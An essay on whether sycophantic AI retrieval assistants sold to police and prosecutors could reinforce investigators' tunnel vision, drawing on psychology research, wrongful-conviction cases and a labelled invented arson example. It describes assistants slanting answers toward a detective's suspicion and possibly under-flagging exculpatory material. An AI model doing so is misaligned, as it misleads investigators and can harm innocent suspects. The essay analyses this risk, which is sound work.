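# Sycophantic AI Search Assistants and Tunnel Vision in Criminal Investigations

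## Tunnel vision and AI assistants that read case files

Police forces and prosecutors' offices have begun to use AI assistants that search the documents in a criminal case and answer questions based on them. A detective uploads the file, which may contain thousands of pages of reports, interview transcripts, phone records and jail calls, and types questions in ordinary English. Within minutes the assistant returns a summary, a timeline or a direct answer, typically with links to the source documents. But detectives usually have some idea of who did it before they open the file. If a detective asks for the evidence against her suspect, will the answer help her test her theory or only reinforce it?

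Tunnel vision means fixing on one suspect or theory, then seeking and interpreting evidence in light of it and discounting the rest. In *The Multiple Dimensions of Tunnel Vision in Criminal Cases*, Findley and Scott (2006) reviewed the cases of more than 170 people cleared by DNA evidence after conviction and found tunnel vision in almost all of them, alongside more familiar causes such as mistaken eyewitnesses and false confessions. They blame ordinary human thinking first, and then the adversary system, which pushes people in certain roles to pursue a suspect too soon or too hard. They also argue that the justice system sometimes requires tunnel vision as a matter of policy or rule. According to the Public Prosecution Service of Canada's *Understanding Tunnel Vision*, the mental processes involved occur in everyone, and neither education nor a conscious effort to avoid them is enough.

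Tunnel vision stems from confirmation bias, the tendency to seek, interpret and remember information in ways that favour what one already believes. The bias is common in everyday life, and it can develop into tunnel vision in an investigation, where a family wants an answer and a prosecutor is waiting for a file. Psychologists study it in experiments with police officers. *What happened and what proves you wrong?*, for example, tests ways of getting officers to look for evidence against their own theory.

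The assistant may worsen tunnel vision through sycophancy, a language model's tendency to fit its answer to the user's stated or implied belief at the expense of accuracy. Researchers have measured this tendency in general-purpose models. A sycophantic assistant would slant its answers towards any suspicion the detective revealed. Even without sycophancy, she could get a one-sided answer by asking a leading query, a question that presupposes the theory it is meant to test. If she asked "What evidence do we have against him?", a perfectly accurate assistant would list the evidence against him and omit the rest of the file. The two problems need different remedies, because a more honest model would do little to correct a leading query.

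### How a retrieval assistant works

The basic design is the retrieval assistant, an AI system that searches a body of documents and writes an answer from what it finds. Engineers call the method retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Vendors' marketing gives few technical settings, but the Forensic Institute of the Civil Police in Brazil's Federal District has published those of Charlie, a system it built for its own use. Carneiro, Meirelles and colleagues (2026), in *CHARLIE*, describe it in enough detail to follow a question through:

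1. The software splits every document into passages. Charlie's are about 1,000 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one), and each overlaps the next by 100 tokens so that the thread doesn't break at the join.
2. An embedding model, a neural network trained for the purpose, turns each passage into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. Passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. The user's question goes through the same model and gets a vector too.
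3. The software compares the question's vector q with each passage's vector p by cosine similarity, q·p / (|q||p|). The result is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and falls as they diverge. Charlie keeps the 100 passages with the highest scores.
4. Another model reads the question together with each of those 100 passages, scores them again with more care, and keeps 25.
5. The 25 passages and the question go to a large language model, which writes the answer. The system keeps links back to the source documents.

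A 2,000-page case file, at roughly 500 tokens a page, contains about a million tokens. If the assistant selects 25 passages of 1,000 tokens each for a question, the model that writes the answer receives only one fortieth of the file. The rest cannot affect that answer.

Suppose a warehouse has burned down and the detective suspects its former manager, Hale. She asks the assistant what links Hale to the fire. A neighbour's statement about Hale's car outside the gate will probably score well in the search. A toll record containing only a number plate, a place and a time may score badly, even if it puts the same car sixty miles away when the fire started. The toll record is disconfirming evidence, which is less probable if the current theory is true than if it is false. Lawyers would call it exculpatory, meaning it tends to clear a suspect or defendant. Carneiro and colleagues concede that when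 the search misses a passage or ranks it poorly, the answer can be incomplete or empty even though the information is in the file.

Retrieval is good at reducing hallucinations, which are statements a model produces with no basis in its sources or in fact, but it doesn't eliminate them. *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (Calder, Oswald and colleagues, 2026) examines 15 possible uses of language models in policing in England and Wales, and notes that a model can still hallucinate when retrieval fails. It ranks omissions and false additions together among the most substantial risks, because either can make a weak case look strong enough to charge. Omissions seem worse for a detective who already has a theory, because a careful reader can check a false addition against the source, while an omission leaves no statement to check.

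Some assistants, called agents, run repeated searches on their own. Charlie's later version breaks a complex request into small questions and asks each one of every document. That takes one search per fact per document, so extracting six facts from each of a year's traffic accident reports (about 2,000) would take about 12,000 searches. This could help against tunnel vision, because every document gets searched whether or not it resembles the original request. However, the small questions are still derived from that request. Commercial agents have looser instructions. LeoTech, which sells an agent called VerusAI to police, invites customers to "Ask the Agent to solve a crime". An agent with that much freedom could look for other suspects, or it could keep searching for information about the first one.

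An assistant can also skip retrieval and give the model the whole file at once, provided the file fits within the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at one time. Charlie's model takes up to 131,000 tokens, about an eighth of the imaginary file above, though some commercial models now accept a million or more. This avoids losing passages in a search, but a two-page summary of 2,000 pages still leaves out nearly everything, and the model selects what to include.

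### What vendors sell to police and prosecutors

Truleo, an American company that claims on its Police1 profile that more than 1,100 agencies use its platform, offers case summarization along with other police software. A detective uploads the case materials and gets back a report. The company's press release, Police1's *1st cold case analyzed by A.I. sparks renewed federal effort*, describes its use in the case of Rita Papakee, a mother of four who has been missing for over a decade and whose file included sonar scans, phone records and social media posts. Truleo's 27-page report sorted the tips by priority, identified discrepancies in witness interviews and laid out a timeline. Because of the report, the Meskwaki Nation police in Iowa went to the FBI, and cadaver dogs searched a different area but found nothing significant.

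According to Government Technology, the San Francisco start-up Longeye makes the phone data, jail calls, emails, handwritten notes and GPS records from a single case searchable. Axios' *What AI means for the future of policing* reported that 12 agencies were testing it, while The Indiana Lawyer's 2026 article *Detectives test out a potential crime-fighting partner* reported 35 in the early stages of adopting it. Longeye draws only on what police have uploaded, attaches a citation and a link to each piece of analysis, and keeps an audit trail. A detective in Oklahoma City told reporters that she used to spend about 20 hours a week on murder suspects' jail calls and now spends fewer than five. A colleague used Longeye to translate ten calls and found a confession to child rape. Longeye says that in Redmond, Washington, its software picked out a "confession-like conversation" that led officers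 to a spent shell casing.

These finds all help the prosecution, which is natural when the customers are detectives. They may be excellent police work, but they don't show how the software handles a call that favours the defence. Most of the cases in which police have used Longeye have yet to reach a verdict, so courts have hardly tested it. The company offers public defenders a discount, and a private defence investigator who has tried the software compares it to employing an intern.

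Veritone Assess, new in 2026, comes closer to an auditor. It compares the case file with a standard that the user supplies, such as a department's manual, an investigative checklist or a criminal statute, and Veritone says that it flags inconsistencies, missing information and gaps in the evidence. According to Police1's *How Veritone Assess is helping investigators move cold cases forward*, it might flag, for example, a witness whom nobody interviewed again, an item that an officer described but that is missing from the evidence log, or a disagreement among several witnesses about an important detail. Officer Media Group's editorial staff (2026) write in *OFFICER Labs* that it can process over 2,000 documents and deliver in hours a report that used to take weeks. Assess also has a chatbot, and the user can give it a persona such as "Homicide Detective".

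The legal publisher Thomson Reuters markets a version of CoCounsel Legal to prosecutors. It summarises police reports and witness statements, builds timelines and drafts charging documents. The company also promotes it as a way to comply with *Brady v. Maryland*, the 1963 Supreme Court decision that requires American prosecutors to hand material exculpatory evidence to the defence. *Brady compliance and CoCounsel Legal* gives a sample prompt for finding exculpatory evidence, inconsistencies between witnesses and "evidence contradicting the prosecution theory". The company says such a review takes about 90 minutes, down from eight hours or more. The product page, *CoCounsel Legal*, also advertises cross-examination questions based on the prosecutor's "case theory". The same software can therefore look for weaknesses in a theory or help to argue it, depending on what the user requests.

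A similar point applies to Closure, which police in Anchorage, Alaska, have adopted under a five-year, $375,000 contract. Axios' *AI is reshaping police detective work, starting with cold cases* (2026) reports that Closure can offer detectives alternative theories and suspects after going through all the evidence. These alternatives seem suited to countering tunnel vision. Anchorage's police chief, Sean Case, says the process helps detectives "tighten up loose ends" before trial and so reduces surprises in court. That could mean discovering that they have the wrong person, or preparing a reply to a defence lawyer who will argue that they do.

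### What critics fear and what vendors answer

In *Will AI Sycophancy Contaminate Law Enforcement?*, Laperruque (2026), who works on surveillance policy at the Center for Democracy & Technology, expects that it will because of the incentives involved. People gravitate towards agreeable answers, often without noticing. They rate agreeable systems higher and use them more, and training on those preferences makes the systems more agreeable, which increases use further. He expects detectives to rely more on summaries that affirm their suspicions, and warns that prosecutors' assistants may become too sparing in what they label as *Brady* material. A slant in the user's favour would be enough to matter, even if nothing were fabricated. He wants independent tests for sycophancy before police rely on such tools, and thinks the best course may be to stop buying them for now.

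Laperruque reports no measurements of any police product. His argument looks weakest where it assumes that officers' reactions feed back into the model's training, because he doesn't show that any of these vendors allows this. Thomson Reuters says that nothing entered into CoCounsel ever trains the underlying models. Still, a police tool could be sycophantic without this feedback. Calder and colleagues expect most police tools to run on general commercial models, and such a model would keep any sycophancy from its original training. Purchasing decisions could also favor sycophantic tools, since police departments might not renew a contract for a product whose summaries kept pointing away from detectives' suspects, however accurate it was.

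Vendors reply that investigators already leave evidence unread. Axios cites a survey by Cellebrite, which sells software for extracting data from phones, in which nearly 70% of investigators said they lacked the time to review all the digital data in their cases. Longeye's chief executive, Guillaume Delépine, gives a similar figure and says that critical calls and interviews go untouched. Case says that Anchorage screens out some cases altogether because it lacks capacity. On this view, the assistant shouldn't be compared with a detective who reads every page, because no such detective exists. Calder and colleagues make a similar point about video. A search for "person on a bicycle" may miss some frames, but if a manual search would take weeks, finding some frames may be better than finding none.

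A toll record can't clear a suspect if nobody reads it, and software that checks an evidence log against 2,000 documents will sometimes find what a tired person would have missed. But software can save time without covering more of the file. If a detective cuts the time she spends listening to calls from 20 hours a week to five, what she misses in the other 15 depends on what she asked the software to look for. If she asked for confessions, she may hear less of the evidence that would clear the caller than she did before.

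Vendors also say that a human checks everything. "The biggest safeguard is the detective utilizing it," a Veritone employee told Police1, and Delépine tells agencies to take the original evidence to court, not the chatbot. Checking citations will catch invented or garbled quotations, but not the toll record that the answer omitted. The person doing the checking is also the one whose theory shaped the question.

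*Landscape Study of Generative Artificial Intelligence in the Criminal Justice System* (Smith, Shute and colleagues, 2025), a survey funded by the US National Institute of Justice, found little empirical evidence for or against the benefits that vendors promise. This is partly because evaluators have no agreed standard for judging a summary. Calder and colleagues point out that what counts as a "good" one is highly subjective. Research on investigators goes back decades and research on sycophantic models is growing fast, but claims about detectives using these AI products are usually inferred from both.

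For now, much depends on what detectives type. Thomson Reuters offers a sample prompt for finding evidence against the prosecution's own theory, and Truleo, in a line that Laperruque quotes, encourages police to ask "what am I missing?" The sample question for Assess, a chatbot for sifting jail calls, is whether the speakers talked about "any type of crime that I'm investigating". All three are reasonable, but a detective who is already sure who did it has little reason to think of the first two.

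## How investigators settle on one suspect

A detective's certainty usually begins as a practical decision about where to look first. *Dissecting a Criminal Investigation* (Rossmo, 2021) explains that after a murder or rape by a stranger, tips and database searches can leave the police with hundreds or even thousands of suspects to rank. A man with a motive and no alibi rightly goes near the top. This becomes tunnel vision if his rank then changes what the detective searches for, how she interprets what she finds, and how much evidence she needs to move him down. Psychologists have tested these steps on officers, students, judges and forensic examiners, mostly with invented or adapted cases. The results broadly support the idea, but less consistently than most accounts of tunnel vision suggest.

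### The first suspect

One well-known set of experiments uses a mock police file on the shooting of a man named Marks. *A Recipe for Bias* (O'Brien, 2009) describes the file, which includes interviews with 22 witnesses, photo line-ups and ballistics reports. Early evidence in the file points to one plausible suspect, Bill Briggs. Marks had fired him months earlier, he has no alibi, and a shop clerk hesitantly identifies him as the man who bought cigarettes three blocks away fifteen minutes before the shooting. Police then find an unregistered gun of the right calibre in his flat.

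After that the case becomes less clear. The shooting probably happened an hour later than the police first thought, so the cigarettes matter less. The clerk remembers a goatee, and Briggs never wore one. Marks had an ounce of cocaine in his bedroom, and his nephew, who had a gambling problem, stood to inherit half his fortune. Someone who doesn't look like Briggs has tried to pawn things resembling those missing from the house.

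In *Prime Suspect*, another 2009 article, O'Brien asked some student readers to name a suspect early and let others read on without naming one. Those who named a suspect then looked for evidence against him and read what they found as confirming his guilt. Kassin, Dror and Kukucka (2013), in *The forensic confirmation bias*, summarize this as a weak suspect becoming the prime suspect. *What happened and what proves you wrong?* gives the effect size in O'Brien's work as roughly d = 0.60, meaning that the averages of two groups differed by about 0.6 standard deviations, which is conventionally a medium effect.

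O'Brien also tested two ways of reducing this bias. Some readers who had named a suspect then had to explain how he could be innocent and argue against their own case. Afterwards they looked no more biased than readers who had never named anyone. Others had to name two more suspects, and they stayed as biased as readers who had named only one. If this holds for detectives, software that lists alternative suspects, as Closure does in Anchorage, may do little to reduce bias unless someone also has to argue that the main suspect is innocent.

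Deciding to arrest a suspect may not narrow detectives' thinking. Fahsing and Ask (2016) gave 124 English and Norwegian officers descriptions of missing-person cases and asked them to write down every explanation worth investigating. Some versions mentioned that the police had decided to arrest a particular suspect, but this made no significant difference to the number of explanations officers wrote down. A second study, with 166 Norwegian recruits, found a drop too small to be statistically significant. The researchers concede that one sentence in a case file may not feel like a real arrest.

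Results from simulations are also mixed. *Identifying Hypothesis Confirmation Behaviors in a Simulated Murder Investigation* reports two studies in which people worked a murder case on a computer. In one, seeking confirming information did not distinguish those who solved the case from those who failed, although those who failed stored more of it. In the other, those who failed tended to settle on a suspect early and then gather support for that choice. Dando and Ormerod (2017) provide the closest thing to field evidence, a study of 60 decision logs from two British police forces. Less experienced investigators tended to follow a single hypothesis throughout, while experienced ones considered several at the start and again near the end.

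### What the investigator looks for next

In *Let's find the evidence*, Rassin, Eerland and Kuijpers (2010) tested whether having a suspect affects which inquiries people think are worthwhile. In three studies, participants read a case file and chose from a list of further police inquiries, some likely to incriminate the suspect and others likely to clear him. Their first view of his guilt guided their choices, and they chose more incriminating inquiries when the crime was more serious or the existing evidence was stronger. But incriminating inquiries hardly ever made up more than half of their choices, so participants showed no general preference for them.

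In a later experiment, reported in *Context effect and confirmation bias in criminal fact finding*, Rassin (2020) gave 105 Dutch criminal judges a ten-page file on a street assault. Fifty-five judges read a version in which the suspect was a psychopath with a longer criminal record and an untrustworthy-looking, computer-generated face. The victim's injuries were also worse, and the evidence in the suspect's favour came later in the file. The other 50 read a milder version. Legally, none of these differences is evidence that he did it, yet 62% of the judges who read the harsher version would have convicted him, against 32% of the others. The first group also chose more incriminating inquiries from a list of 18, an average of 2.67 against 1.98 (d = 0.58), while the two groups barely differed in the number of exonerating inquiries they chose.

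Rassin then sorted the same judges by verdict and found a different pattern. Those who convicted and those who acquitted chose almost the same number of incriminating inquiries (2.34 and 2.35), but the convicting judges chose fewer exonerating ones, averaging 0.76 compared with 1.75 (d = 0.88). This comparison is weaker than the first, because nobody assigned the verdicts at random, and a thorough judge may be more inclined both to acquit and to keep investigating. The labels are also rough, because Rassin counts a DNA test of the victim's clothes as incriminating, though it could easily clear the suspect.

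Still, the result supports the hypothesis that a detective who is sure of her suspect won't think to ask an assistant what might clear him.

When evidence comes from a person, the investigator's expectations can also change the evidence itself. Kassin and two co-workers had some volunteers commit a mock crime and others do nothing wrong, then had them questioned by interrogators who had been led to presume guilt or innocence. Kassin and colleagues recount that interrogators who presumed guilt asked more incriminating questions and pushed harder for a confession. This made the suspects sound defensive, and people who listened to the tapes judged them guilty even when they were innocent. A transcript of such an interview would partly reflect the interrogator's theory.

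### How the same fact comes to count against him

The Finnish university Åbo Akademi reports an example from the Swedish psychologist Karl Ask in which officers judged a killing where a woman had locked a door. Officers who had heard about phone threats thought she had locked it to keep the killer from coming back. Those who had heard a story about jealousy took the locked door to mean that she was the killer.

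In *Motivational sources of confirmation bias in criminal investigations*, Ask and Granhag (2005) gave 50 investigators and 68 students a homicide file that either gave a female suspect a motive or pointed to an alternative culprit. Students who knew about the alternative found the evidence against the woman less incriminating. The investigators, who had 12 years' experience on average, thought the details pointed to her in both versions. The experiment therefore didn't show that a different theory changes how investigators read the evidence. Perhaps they suspected her even without being given a motive.

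A second experiment by the same pair, in 2007, produced a clearer result. Forty-nine investigators read about a suspect with a motive and then a witness statement that either supported or contradicted her guilt. When the statement contradicted her guilt, they rated the witness as less reliable, gave the statement less weight and judged the viewing conditions to be worse. Ratings of the witness's credibility differed in the same direction, but not significantly. In 2008 Ask, Rebelius and Granhag found the same double standard in 117 police trainees. The trainees judged ten metres too far for a reliable identification when the witness contradicted their theory, but close enough when the witness supported it.

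Some of this scepticism is sound. If a detective has strong grounds for thinking that Hale, the former manager in the warehouse fire, set it, then a witness who gives him an alibi is more likely to be mistaken than she would otherwise be. But the alibi should still lower the detective's confidence. Suppose the detective puts the probability of Hale's guilt at 90%, or odds of 9 to 1, and the witness is four times as likely to give this account if he is innocent as if he is guilty. Dividing the odds by four gives 9 to 4, or about 69%. A detective who stays at 90%, reasoning that the witness must have the wrong night because Hale did it, is using the theory to dismiss the evidence against it.

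The bias is stronger toward guilt than toward innocence. Marksteiner and colleagues (2010) found that police trainees who began by suspecting guilt rated incriminating evidence as more reliable, while those who began by believing the suspect innocent showed no matching preference. Steve Charman of Florida International University gave 89 American officers a homicide case that opened with incriminating, exonerating or neutral evidence, followed by a series of ambiguous items. FIU News' *Guilty until proven innocent* describes what Charman calls a "bias snowball effect", in which the more an officer believed in the suspect's guilt at the start, the more incriminating the later items seemed, except for the alibi. Even officers who started with exonerating evidence ended up more suspicious than they had begun. The ambiguous items apparently raised suspicion by themselves, which is a reason to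 worry about any long list of "links" to a suspect, whether a person or an AI compiles it.

The order of evidence also seems to matter, though researchers disagree about how. In a study of 166 sworn officers, Wallace (2015) found that belief in guilt was lower when the exculpatory evidence came first. In some experiments with students, the latest evidence had the most influence instead. Missing evidence can also get less attention than it deserves. Eerland and Rassin (2012) had law students read about a fistfight and found partial support for the idea that people give more weight to a trace investigators found than to one they looked for and failed to find, even when both are equally informative.

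### Forensic examiners

Laboratory evidence may fail to correct a detective's mistake, because an examiner who knows the detective's theory may repeat it. Kassin and colleagues collect several experiments in which this seems to have happened. In one, five experienced fingerprint experts unknowingly re-examined pairs of prints that they had declared a match years earlier. This time they were told that the prints came from a notorious misidentification, and only one of the five still called them a match. In a follow-up, six experts judged eight pairs each in what they took for routine work. Learning that the suspect had been in custody at the time of the crime led them to change 17% of their originally correct match decisions. A meta-analysis estimated the effect sizes at 0.45 and 0.41, although these estimates can't be very precise with only eleven experts in all.

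Knowing about a case may influence even how analysts interpret DNA. In a real gang-rape case, analysts who knew that prosecutors needed corroboration for a plea deal concluded that a complex DNA mixture implicated one of the men. Researchers later gave the same sample to 17 analysts who knew nothing about the case. One agreed with the original conclusion, four found the sample inconclusive and 12 excluded the man. This comparison involved only one mixture, and the original analysts may have differed from the 17 in more than what they knew about the case.

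Examiners can be biased even earlier, when they decide what to collect. In *The Forensic Confirmation Bias: A Comparison Between Experts and Novices*, 58 crime scene investigators and 36 students examined an ambiguous mock crime scene. Beforehand, some were told it was a suicide, some were told it was a violent death, and the rest were told nothing. The information changed their first impression and the number of traces they wanted to secure, and traces that aren't secured never reach the file.

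The failures to replicate come mainly from one Dutch laboratory. Twelve shoe-print examiners judged eight pairs of shoes and prints, and suggestive case information made no difference. Six firearms examiners judged six pairs of bullets twice, several months apart, once with a biasing story and once without. They changed their minds in 10 of 36 judgements, but the story did not significantly affect the direction of the change. The Dutch researchers suggest that strict procedures protected the examiners from bias. The shoe-print procedure, for example, requires them to score each feature and then total the scores. Kassin and colleagues reply that the stories may have been too weak to create an expectation. Both explanations are plausible, and the samples are too small to show which is right. In the polygraph research, ten Israeli police examiners tended to score unclear charts as deceptive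 if they heard that the person had later confessed, but the information did not sway them when the charts were clear.

### Pressure from the job

O'Brien also used her Briggs file to test whether building a case to persuade others makes the builder believe it too. In two experiments, with 123 and 96 people, some participants expected others to judge how persuasively they argued. In the first, these people read ambiguous evidence as more consistent with Briggs's guilt than a control group did, and they proposed more inquiries aimed at him. They also shifted their general opinions about evidence, such as how far to trust a line-up, to suit the case. The second experiment showed the same pattern on fewer measures. Telling people that the experimenters would judge them on their procedure, or on getting the right answer, had no effect in either study, contrary to earlier research on accountability.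 O'Brien suspects that those participants did not really feel accountable.

Prosecutors have to persuade, and they publicly commit themselves to a suspect's guilt when they file charges. Her participants were mostly young people with little at stake, so the experiments don't show how large the effect is among prosecutors, but it's hard to see why a real trial would weaken it.

A heavy caseload may also make investigators less responsive to new evidence. Half of the investigators in the 2007 witness experiment had to finish within 20 minutes. The deadline had little effect on their double standard towards witnesses, but those with unlimited time responded more to what the witness said. In a study of 104 investigators, Ask, Granhag and Rebelius (2011) reminded some that a good investigator is efficient, reminded others that a good investigator is thorough, and gave the rest no reminder. New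 witness evidence changed the "thorough" group's view of guilt the most. This suggests that officers may be less likely to change their minds about a suspect if their force rewards them for closing cases quickly.

Contact with victims can also affect an investigator's emotions. Ask and Granhag had 61 investigators write about something that had made them angry or sad before judging an assault case. The sad investigators' ratings of the suspect's guilt depended on whether a witness implicated the suspect, while the angry investigators gave much the same rating either way.

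Colleagues' theories can also influence investigators. Kerstholt and Eikelboom (2007) asked 38 Dutch crime analysts to review two cases, after telling half of them the investigating team's theory, which the researchers had chosen because it was plausible but unlikely. Those who knew the theory were more likely to arrive at it themselves. Analysts with seven years' experience did no better than those with seven months'. Police bring in independent analysts partly to get a second opinion, but knowing the team's theory seems to have made the analysts' opinions less independent. Specialist experience may not help much either. In *What happened and what proves you wrong?*, which uses the wrongful conviction in the Dutch Schiedam case, German officers with ties to the criminal investigation office rated the innocent suspect about nine points guiltier on a 100-point scale than other participants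 did.

### What exonerations can and can't prove

Experiments show that people can reason this way but not how often it leads to convictions, so researchers turn to cases that went wrong. The criminologists Kim Rossmo and Joycelyn Pollock analysed 50 wrongful convictions and other failed investigations. According to Hot Air's *How confirmation bias sends innocent people to prison* (2019), they found that confirmation bias figured prominently, and that groupthink and the pressure to solve highly publicised crimes reinforced it. FindLaw quotes their advice to avoid "premature shifts to suspect-based investigations", meaning that detectives should establish what happened before they try to prove who did it.

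These cases are all failures, though, and reviewers who know that a man is innocent will easily see where the police should have doubted his guilt. Detectives who fix early on the right person may drop just as many leads, but nobody writes a report about them. The same objection applies to Findley and Scott, who found tunnel vision in almost every DNA exoneration they reviewed. We can't know whether tunnel vision causes wrongful convictions without knowing how common it is in correct ones.

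*Predicting Erroneous Convictions* (2012), by Jon Gould and colleagues, compared 260 wrongful convictions for violent crimes with 200 "near misses", in which prosecutors charged an innocent person but then dismissed the case or a court acquitted. Ten factors helped to distinguish the groups, including withheld evidence, forensic errors, a weak defence and, surprisingly, a weak prosecution case. False confessions did not. A panel of experts who studied the cases thought tunnel vision helped to explain the surprising result, because officials who were already committed to a suspect kept going when thin evidence should have stopped them. Since everyone in both groups was innocent, the comparison can show why the system failed to catch a mistake, but it is much less useful for explaining why police picked the wrong person in the first place.

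One error can also produce others. Kassin and colleagues report that 78% of DNA exonerations involving a false confession also involved at least one other kind of bad evidence, most often faulty forensic science. The confession came first in 65% of those cases. One would expect this pattern if confessions contaminate later evidence, though it doesn't prove that they did in any particular case.

The National Registry of Exonerations, an American database run by several universities, is the largest source of numbers on withheld evidence. Its 2020 report, *Government Misconduct and Convicting the Innocent*, covered 2,400 exonerations from 1989 to early 2019 and found that officials had concealed exculpatory evidence in 44% of them. For 2024, the registry recorded 147 exonerations and found official misconduct in 104, but that broader category also includes acts such as perjury by officials and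 coercion of witnesses.

The registry counts only people who have cleared their names, and discovering a hidden document is one of the main ways to do that. The 44% rate of officials hiding evidence therefore can't be applied to all wrongful convictions. If the crucial page sits unnoticed in a file that both sides already have, a person wrongly convicted may never appear in the registry. The figures probably understate how much evidence people overlook, which is the part of the problem that better search could reduce.

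### Michael Morton

On 13 August 1986, somebody beat Christine Morton to death in her bed in Williamson County, Texas. Her husband Michael had left for his supermarket job at about 5:30 that morning, after leaving her a note in the bathroom. The previous day had been his birthday, and the note said he felt hurt that she had fallen asleep on him, but it ended with an abbreviation for "I love you". It reads as if he expected her to wake up and find it. Investigators saw it as evidence of a motive, and prosecutors told the jury that he had killed her in a rage because she refused sex. The medical examiner testified that, based on her stomach contents, she had probably died while he was still at home. No witness or physical evidence tied him to the killing. The jury convicted him in February 1987, and he received a life sentence.

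The sheriff's file contained evidence pointing away from Christine's husband. Eleven days after the murder, Christine's mother had told the lead investigator, Sergeant Don Wood, that the couple's three-year-old son, Eric, had described a "monster" with a big moustache hitting his mother and had said that his father was not at home. Neighbours had told officers about a man who repeatedly parked a green van on the street behind the house and walked into the woods there. The file also contained a message that Christine's credit card might have turned up at a shop in San Antonio.

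Together, the small child's account of a monster and the report of a van described a stranger at the house while Michael was away. A detective who was still trying to find out what had happened would have had good reason to pursue them. Each was weak evidence on its own, as police receive many reports of vans and a small child's story about a monster is hard to rely on, and their importance is more obvious in hindsight than it was in 1986.

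Wood had taken part in the conversation himself. Before the trial, the defence pressed for his reports, and the judge ordered the prosecutor, Ken Anderson, to provide them for private review. The few pages placed in the court's sealed file included neither Eric's account nor the report of the van. Years later, Morton's new lawyers obtained the transcript through a public records request. In 2013 a judge examining Anderson's conduct found that he had deliberately concealed evidence favourable to Morton. Anderson had testified that he couldn't remember the details and believed he would have disclosed such material. He eventually accepted a ten-day jail sentence for contempt of court and gave up his law licence.

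The day after Christine died, her brother found a bloodstained bandana that police had missed near a building site behind the house. Morton's lawyers began fighting for DNA tests in 2005. The district attorney's office opposed them, and an appeals court did not order a test of the bandana until 2010. It carried Christine's blood and DNA that a database matched to another man, Mark Alan Norwood. DNA also linked Norwood to the killing of Debra Masters Baker, who was beaten to death in her bed in Austin in 1988, while Morton was in prison. The bandana evidence freed Morton in October 2011 after nearly 25 years, and a jury convicted Norwood of Christine's murder in 2013.

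A good search tool could have found the van report and Eric's account within seconds, if anyone had asked it for evidence pointing to someone other than the husband. That might have helped a supervisor, or a new prosecutor who hadn't read the file. It wouldn't have told Wood anything new about a conversation he had taken part in, and it couldn't have helped Morton's lawyers search documents that the prosecution never gave them. The English case of Liam Allan is a better argument for search, because his rape trial collapsed in 2017 over phone messages that police already held.

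### Guy Paul Morin

In an Ontario case, the police changed evidence as well as missing it. Nine-year-old Christine Jessop disappeared from home in Queensville in October 1984, and searchers found her body on 31 December. Detectives became interested in Guy Paul Morin, a young neighbour, after hearing that he was a "weird-type guy". Time records showed that he had left work near Toronto at 3.32 p.m., too late to reach Queensville before about 4.15. Christine's mother and brother had originally said that they came home at about 4.10 and found her gone. After detectives interviewed them again, the two changed the time to about 4.35, which would have given Morin time to abduct her.

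A first jury acquitted him in 1986, a second convicted him in 1992, and DNA cleared him in 1995. Fred Kaufman, the judge who led the public inquiry, blamed tunnel vision of "staggering proportions" in his 1998 report. He also found that two employees of the provincial forensic laboratory had known before the first trial that the fibre evidence was contaminated and had kept this from the prosecution and the defence. In 2020 Toronto police used DNA to identify the killer as Calvin Hoover, a family acquaintance who had died in 2015.

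No search of the case file could have revealed what the laboratory staff kept to themselves. A search could have revealed the altered time, though, because the family's earlier and later accounts both existed. A reader who compared them in order could have seen that the time had moved just far enough to make Morin's guilt possible. Someone who asked only when the family got home, and received the most recent answer, would have concluded that Morin had time to commit the crime.

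## How the wording of a query decides which evidence is found

A retrieval assistant ranks passages by their similarity to the question, not by whether they support or undermine the detective's theory. But her theory shapes her question, and therefore affects which passages rank highest.

### Similarity search

The software ranks passages by cosine similarity, q·p / (|q||p|), where q is the question's vector and p is a passage's vector. The numerator multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results. Dividing by the vectors' lengths means that only their directions affect the score. The software keeps the k passages with the highest scores. It leaves out the passage ranked k + 1, however important it is, and still returns k passages when only two of them are useful.

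Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, and no single number has an obvious meaning. Suppose, though, that there were only three, which measured how far a text is about Hale (the former manager in the warehouse fire), about fire and about anything else. "Evidence that Hale set the fire" might then be (1, 1, 0), and "What could have caused the fire?" might be (0, 1, 0). Three invented passages would score as follows:

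| Passage | "Evidence that Hale set the fire" | "What could have caused the fire?" |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbour saw Hale's car before the fire (1, 1, 1) | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| Electrician warned that a fuse box could catch fire (0, 1, 1) | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Toll record of a number plate (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 |

When the question leaves out Hale's name, the electrician ranks above the neighbour in the search results. The toll record scores zero for both questions because it shares no words with them.

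A query that names a suspect therefore favours passages that name him, and these are more likely to be incriminating than the rest of the file. Evidence against a suspect is usually about his own threats, debts or movements, while evidence in his favour is often about somebody or something else, such as a lead on another person, or a till receipt or camera log that may establish his alibi. In the Morton case, for example, the neighbours who reported the green van had no reason to mention Michael Morton.

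### A constructed arson file

The following example and its search results are invented to show the mechanism. The file on a warehouse fire contains twelve notes. Five point toward Hale, whom the company had dismissed, four point away from him, and three do neither. The assistant keeps the five notes closest to the query (k = 5).

| Note | Points | Returned for "Evidence that Hale set the fire" | Returned for "What could have caused the fire?" |
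|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour saw Hale's car at the gate that evening | Toward | Yes | |
| Colleague heard Hale say the place deserved to burn | Toward | Yes | Yes |
| Letter dismissing Hale, three weeks before the fire | Toward | Yes | |
| Hale bought a can of petrol the day before | Toward | Yes | Yes |
| Locksmith says the intruder had a key | Toward | | |
| Toll record puts a number plate sixty miles away | Away | | |
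| Electrician warned that a fuse box could catch fire | Away | | Yes |
| Guard saw teenagers burning rubbish behind the building | Away | | Yes |
| Owner doubled the insurance a fortnight earlier | Away | | |
| Hale's payroll record | Neither | Yes | |
| Fire brigade's log of arrival times | Neither | | Yes |
| Weather report | Neither | | |

The first question returns four notes toward Hale, none away and one neutral. The second returns two, two and one. A useful measure of the difference is recall of disconfirming evidence, the share of all the disconfirming items in a file that a search or summary brings out:

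recall of disconfirming evidence = disconfirming items returned / disconfirming items in the file

The first question finds none of the four notes that support Hale, and the second finds two. All five notes returned by the first search are genuine and concern Hale, so it would score well on a test that measured only relevance. But the detective sees four notes against Hale and none for him, while the whole file contains five against and four for.

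The open question also misses evidence, finding only two of the five incriminating notes. A sensible detective would ask both questions, but she would still have only two of the four notes that point away from the suspect. She would find the toll record only by asking where the car went that night, and the insurance letter only by asking who profited from the fire. Software could run such searches automatically, even if she had not thought of them.

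Increasing k would solve the problem in a file of twelve notes, since k = 12 returns everything. In a file of 2,000 pages, hundreds of passages might mention the main suspect, and these could fill the extra places.

### What people type

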